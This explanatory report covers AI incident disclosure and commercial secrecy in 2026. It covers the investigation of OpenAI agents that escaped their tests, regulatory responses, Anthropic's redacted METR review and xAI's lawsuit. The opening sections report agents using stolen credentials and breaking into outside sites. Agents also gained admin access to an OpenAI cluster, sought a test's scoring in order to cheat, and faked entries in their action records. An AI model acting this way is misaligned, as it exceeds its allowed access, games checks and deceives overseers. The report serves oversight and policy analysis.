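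The investigators could publicly describe the general terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public. Citing intellectual property, it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company had more than 100. The investigators stated at the top of the public report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response.

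METR, which is funded largely by donations, took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. Redwood receives money from Coefficient Giving, but this is unlikely to bias it towards OpenAI because Coefficient's main donor invested in Anthropic.

Access probably gave OpenAI more influence than money did. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR must avoid upsetting companies if they want to be invited back. METR more or less concedes this in a footnote, where the investigators write that they worried about discouraging other developers from calling in outsiders, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell how a blunter version would have differed.

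On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 agent records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They received a much larger set on the third visit, and Greenblatt later wrote that it had greatly changed their understanding of what the agents were trying to do. If the work had ended after two days as planned, the public would have received a less accurate report from the same respected investigators.

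The investigators couldn't read everything in six days, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, for much of the analysis. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them. According to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders but object that the company chose both the investigators and what they saw, which an airline can't do after a crash.

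### What the two reports added

OpenAI and METR published their reports on the same day, and neither report verifies the other. METR's investigators didn't see OpenAI's report beforehand and had no mandate to confirm its contents.

OpenAI's report covers a longer period and is the main source for the missed warnings in May and June, the damage to OpenAI's own systems after July 13, and the effects on other companies. Much of this was embarrassing to the company, so the report can't be dismissed as public relations.

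METR disclosed more about the agents. Its investigators counted roughly 1,200 that had joined the unauthorised message board and 700 that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI had said in July that its models were trying to steal the answers to a test, but METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on tasks they believed were impossible. OpenAI's August statement gives a similar account. The correction matters because hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive.

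The two accounts also differ in emphasis. OpenAI quotes several agents that refused on ethical grounds to join the attack. Those refusals are worth studying, but METR calculated that more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board quickly joined. Someone who read only OpenAI's statement might think refusals were more common than they were.

Nobody outside OpenAI has checked some of its most reassuring claims. For example, OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. It also says the safeguards in its public products can make this sort of behaviour over 100 times less likely. Both claims may be true, but they concern safeguards, which OpenAI had excluded from the investigators' remit.

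### Did any law require a report?

Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a state hearing on August 10 that the break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to Mission Local. Because nobody was hurt, it could have qualified for reporting only as deception by a model.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, wrote in July that the incident arguably involved deception, but that it was harder to show that it demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They also pointed out that the law is circular, because a company has to report an event only if it involved deception, yet officials often need a report to tell whether it did.

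The evidence of deception became stronger after Snow spoke. METR's investigators found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their actions, and that about 7% of the records METR studied contained faked entries. But these entries were small experiments, and the agents apparently wanted to fool an automated scoring program, not their human supervisors. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control, which makes it harder to argue that the risk was no higher than before.

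A California reporting requirement would have changed little by itself. OpenAI would have had until August 4 to send the state a short, confidential description, and it had already disclosed more than that in its public statement of July 21.

European law is a better fit. OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice, and the Hugging Face break-in probably qualified as a serious security breach, though the Commission couldn't yet impose fines. The wiki incident is less clear because, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, it was neither an obvious security breach nor a cause of serious harm. OpenAI filed a report anyway.

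The Commission has refused to say when it received that report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because it would show whether the law made OpenAI tell an authority what it was unwilling to tell the public, or only required a filing after Reuters had already made the information public.

### The Federal Trade Commission steps in

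On September 30 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation during the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). A day before the confirmation, technology leaders had signed a voluntary AI accord at the White House. In *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, Ruberry (2026) called the investigation the first major American regulatory action since the reports of rogue agents.

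On October 15 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency has not accused either company of breaking the law.

### Does enforcement punish openness?

Both companies that received subpoenas had published accounts of their own incidents. A rival that had hidden a similar event might conclude it was right to do so. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that, under a voluntary system, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a European assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI and Anthropic have no equivalent assurance in the United States.

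The FTC's powers may add to the problem. Much of its consumer protection work concerns misleading statements, and detailed published safety promises give investigators more to compare with a company's conduct. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to promise less as well as report less.

Leaving disclosure to OpenAI didn't work very well. It disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in a day, when another company already had the evidence, but stayed silent about the wiki for weeks, when apparently nobody outside had traced the agents to OpenAI. Two cases don't prove that OpenAI discloses incidents only when outsiders already have evidence, and the alignment problems it published on July 20 suggest otherwise. But outside researchers also found the 12 further sites, and a member of Congress who asked for a count of similar events didn't get one. A regulator probably couldn't have learned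 the full number without the power to demand documents.

The effect on future disclosure depends on what the FTC does with those documents. Suppose that disclosing an incident does a company 20 units of harm through bad publicity and legal trouble, and that hiding it does 60 units of harm if outsiders find out, which happens one time in four.

| Policy | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of hiding |
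|---|---|---|
| No investigation | 20 | 60 × ¼ = 15 |
| The regulator investigates only companies that disclose | 30 | 60 × ¼ = 15 |
| The regulator also demands records of undisclosed incidents, and finds three in four | 30 | 60 × ¾ = 45 |

The company stays silent in the first two cases and discloses in the third, even though disclosure now does it more harm. Judging by this example, whose numbers are invented, an investigation need not discourage openness if it makes concealment even riskier.

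The subpoenas partly do this. A demand for documents on safety incidents presumably covers incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic never published. But it doesn't make concealment riskier for a developer that hasn't received one. The FTC could help by sending similar demands to the other companies it is investigating, including any that have disclosed nothing. It could also say that it will be more lenient with companies that disclose promptly and completely. Without such a signal, it is reasonable to fear that investigations will punish openness, but that is a poor reason not to investigate at all. OpenAI's record in 2026 supports compulsory reporting more than it supports leaving the company alone.

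### What earlier sharing could have changed

The most valuable missed warning was already inside OpenAI, so sharing it required no law and no other company. If the team that saw the agents' messages in May had reached OpenAI's security leaders, the staff who dealt with the outage in July would have known that agents were working together to get around their limits, and might have kept the tests switched off. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response, and it has written clearer rules on when staff must pass on a concern and who can stop a test.

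Better sharing between the two companies might also have limited the damage. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, neither company knew they were dealing with the same agents. Hugging Face had already cut the agents off, but they were still active inside OpenAI and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters two days later. If the companies had compared technical traces such as server names on the first call, OpenAI might have stopped the tests in time. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act would probably have protected that exchange, so the obstacle was that neither side suspected a connection.

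A shared reporting body is meant to give other developers and testers early warning of problems like this. Since May, OpenAI's agents had been using login details that people had accidentally left exposed online, including some for Hugging Face accounts. OpenAI may not have worked this out until its investigation in the summer, but even the simpler fact that agents were leaving each other messages and slipping onto the internet would have been useful to anyone running similar tests. Sharing that fact reveals little about how a company trains its models and carries little antitrust risk.

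UK AISI began its own test on July 25. It deliberately gave the agents internet access but didn't tell them how they were allowed to use it, which it later identified as a possible cause of what went wrong. One of the agents reused a login token that another company's agent had left in public view. OpenAI's first statement, on July 21, had mentioned stolen credentials but not that the agents tended to leave things for each other to find. OpenAI didn't publish its full report until a month after AISI's test began.

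## Commercial secrecy: redacted reviews and trade secret claims

In 2026 Anthropic let METR spend 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic then redacted the public report, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers.

Some of that secrecy may be justified, but the company that benefits from a secret usually decides what counts as one. Companies also use trade secret claims to fight disclosure laws, as xAI (now SpaceXAI) is doing in California.

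### What METR saw and concluded

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also showed the team scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, but the team did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

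The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose after October 2025 with how fast it had risen since March 2024.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
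| The same index with every developer's models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, which also uses the redacted evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, Anthropic would have reached only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It was much less sure of the 80% figure, and its team did not all agree that the pace had doubled.

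### What a reader can still check

The public report shows the index scores, including those for unreleased models, which is a real concession by Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models' scores could have attributed the whole increase to a single jump, and that the internal models' scores make this hard to believe. Readers can argue about how to fit the trend, but they can't rerun the tests on the unreleased models.

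Readers can check part of the evidence on the speed of progress but very little of the evidence on AI's role in it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed are redacted. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version.) The cause matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that is twice as fast as before AI contributed much, provided AI is plausibly the reason.

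METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) at least identifies the kinds of evidence that are missing, including forecasts, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

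Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. If the redacted pages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could help every developer move faster, which few people worried about the report's conclusion would want. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't tell which consideration decided any particular redaction.

Anthropic had asked for similar trust before, in support of the opposite conclusion. When its Mythos Preview model turned out much more capable than the trend predicted, the company attributed this to human researchers, not AI assistance. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a passage in which the company called its interviews with those researchers its most direct evidence, and also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

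A check that never happens is harder to notice than a redaction. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. This is unfortunate because the result would have been unusually good evidence on whether frontier developers underinvest in safety. Rivals would also have learned very little about building a better model from a rounded percentage.

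### The August risk report

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

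METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public version alone gave readers little reason to suspect this.

The missing qualification doesn't reveal how Anthropic achieved its speed, so it is hard to see how a rival could have used it. The company could have published a probability instead of just "not yet". If the estimate were 1.97 with a standard error of 0.3, for example, there would be about a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic might have lowered that probability because it thought its estimate was too high, but readers would have learned much more from even 30% than from "not yet".

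Cotra reported in early November that Anthropic had said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The timing may be a coincidence, since METR had published only five days earlier. Still, a company that misleads investors in such a filing can face expensive lawsuits, so it has a stronger reason to be frank there than in a voluntary risk report.

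### xAI's case against California

California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers who offer generative AI to Californians must post a high-level summary of its training data. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) says the summary includes where the data came from, whether it contains personal information and how the developer processed it. The law is mainly about consumer information, but the legal case over it could affect any law that makes AI companies publish what they consider secret.

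xAI sued three days before the law took effect. It argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and that publishing information about them would give competitors a roadmap. Its main claim is that the state would be taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. It also says the law forces it to speak and is too vague to follow.

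The case for the law is that buyers need this information to compare products and that a summary need not reveal anything valuable. Jacqui Irwin, the bill's author, gave the first of these as its purpose. The law firm Goodwin (2026) points out that the property claim depends on whether the law requires companies to disclose trade secrets. xAI acknowledges in its complaint that the law doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be. That helps its vagueness argument but weakens its property argument, because it is hard to show that a law requires companies to disclose trade secrets when it is unclear what they must publish.

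In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land, he found that xAI could sue because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, but that its property claim was too abstract. He also thought the law would probably survive the free speech challenge under a test that weighs the government's interest against the burden on the company, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

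Jones Walker (2026), another law firm, stresses that the judge denied xAI emergency relief but did not declare the law constitutional. xAI appealed, and in July CAIDP expected a decision later in the year. Hattingh notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have already published their summaries, which suggests either that companies can comply without revealing much or that the summaries are too general to be useful.

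In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the leading Supreme Court precedent, a pesticide maker objected to the government using and disclosing safety test results it had submitted to get its products approved. The Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government might owe compensation for revealing data it had promised to keep confidential. But Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the rules in 1978, because it knew the terms and chose to apply anyway.

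States sometimes lose these cases. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette ingredients brand by brand. Legislators who want to publish safety data should therefore say so before they collect it. Because California keeps incident reports confidential, it could face a claim for compensation if it later published a trade secret from one of them.

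### Are companies becoming less open?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing, models and the effects of their products. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed the questions and the list of companies, so the fall doesn't prove that companies disclosed less, but 40 is still a poor average. Companies were least open about training data, computing, and how people used their models after release.

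IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's result shows that a commercial developer can disclose nearly everything on the list. It is a less persuasive example for Anthropic or OpenAI, because IBM isn't at the frontier and has fewer secrets that rivals want.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and might hold back strategic ones on generative AI for six months. Staff told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a rival. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws. If the staff were right, commercial worries can delay safety findings even when the flaw is in another company's product.

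More developers now undergo external review, in which an outside organisation examines their models, records or claims. METR's *Updates* lists ten reviews or tests of a single company's models, safeguards or reports between October 2025 and early November 2026. Seven concerned Anthropic and three OpenAI. Google and Meta took part in a joint METR exercise in early 2026, but neither has its own entry. Anthropic allowed a METR review and was then criticised for its redactions, whereas a company that refuses such a review avoids that criticism.

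### Informing outsiders without informing rivals

| Method | Who sees the evidence | What the public gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential review | A few outside experts | Their conclusions, and a note on what is missing | The company controls access |
| Secure data room | Any approved researcher | Findings that several teams can check | Somebody must inspect what leaves the room |
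| Aggregated results | Whoever combines the figures | A range, an average or a probability | With few companies, an average may expose each one |
| Disclosure to government | Officials | Possibly nothing | Officials may lack expertise, or keep quiet |

METR's work shows how useful confidential review can be. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers can compare these notes across reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report said so. The November note clearly warned readers that this time they had to rely on METR's judgement.

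Such a note works only if the reviewer is willing to annoy the company. METR needs companies' permission to review their material, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its access in future. Money is less of a problem, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. One member of the team had also discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

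A secure data room would reduce the dependence on a single reviewer. The US government already runs research centres where approved academics can analyse confidential records about businesses. Officials check that the results don't identify any company before releasing them. Anthropic's records could be kept in a similar room run by a government institute or a non-profit. A second team could then test the 80% figure without publishing the data behind it. Someone other than Anthropic should check the results before release, because otherwise the company could redact the second team's findings too.

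Mowshowitz would have Congress subpoena the full report. This would overcome a company's refusal, but it would put a real trade secret at risk, because members of Congress have immunity for what they say in debate. Federal agency staff can face prosecution for leaking trade secrets, so an agency such as the testing office CAISI would be a safer recipient. Officials could act on the evidence even if nobody else saw it. The public would still have to trust both the company and the government, which may have its own reasons to play down a danger.

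### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump that relies heavily on confidential checks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports six signatories. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia as present at the meeting, and these are presumably the six.

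The companies agreed to internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that they also promised protections against AI systems accessing computer systems without permission, a sensible response to the summer's break-ins. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

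It is unclear whether anyone beyond the auditors and directors would see the findings. Directors need to know about serious risks, and at OpenAI the warnings from May never reached the leaders who handled the July outage. But directors answer mainly to their own company, so they have little reason to warn a competitor about a shared flaw.

Financial auditing also relies on board committees, but auditors of companies listed in the United States follow common standards and publish an opinion, and a separate body inspects their work. The accord has no comparable legal backing. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that it is "morally binding" and that federal legislation could follow, and Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, confirms that it creates no legally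 binding rules. A company that publicly promised an audit and skipped it might face an FTC complaint for misleading consumers, but this remedy would be slow and uncertain.

The clearest government action since then has been the FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not part of the accord. METR's assessment didn't result from the accord either, because the work began in August. There is no public sign yet that any company has completed an audit under the accord or that Trump's oversight board has started work.

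### When is secrecy justified?

A reasonable test for redacting a detail is whether publishing it would help rivals or attackers do harm more than it would help others prevent it. A company's lost sales aren't enough to justify redaction, because a rival's gain may be just as good for customers. Those losses matter more if disclosure would discourage useful research or speed up a dangerous race.

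| Detail | Help to rivals or attackers | Help in preventing harm | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| An estimate that research is 1.97 times as fast | Slight | Large, because a warning threshold is close | Publish it |
| The share of computing spent on safety | Slight | Moderate | Publish a rounded figure |
| The training methods behind the acceleration | Large | Slight for most readers | Show them to confidential reviewers |
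| The reasons for crediting AI with 80% | Probably mixed | Large | Publish a summary and let a second team check the rest |
| Forecasts for an unreleased model | Large | Large for governments | Give them to government and reviewers |

People will disagree about some of these entries, so it matters who decides. A company has a commercial reason to call too much secret. A reviewer with the final word might allow too much to be published, since it wouldn't bear the commercial cost, and companies would soon stop inviting reviewers in.

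Courts deal with similar disputes in patent and trade secret cases. A judge can restrict documents to outside lawyers and experts, then rule on whether a particular page needs protection. A referee with technical knowledge could do the same for safety reviews. Companies might not accept a referee voluntarily, so legislators would probably have to require one, at least for evidence about whether a developer has crossed a danger threshold.

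Redactions could also expire. Developers replace their models within months, so much of what Anthropic withheld in November 2026 may be worth little to a rival by 2028. Publishing it then would be too late to inform decisions about the models METR studied, but it would let readers check whether METR had judged the evidence fairly. Reviewers and companies would also be more careful if they knew the redacted material would eventually be published.
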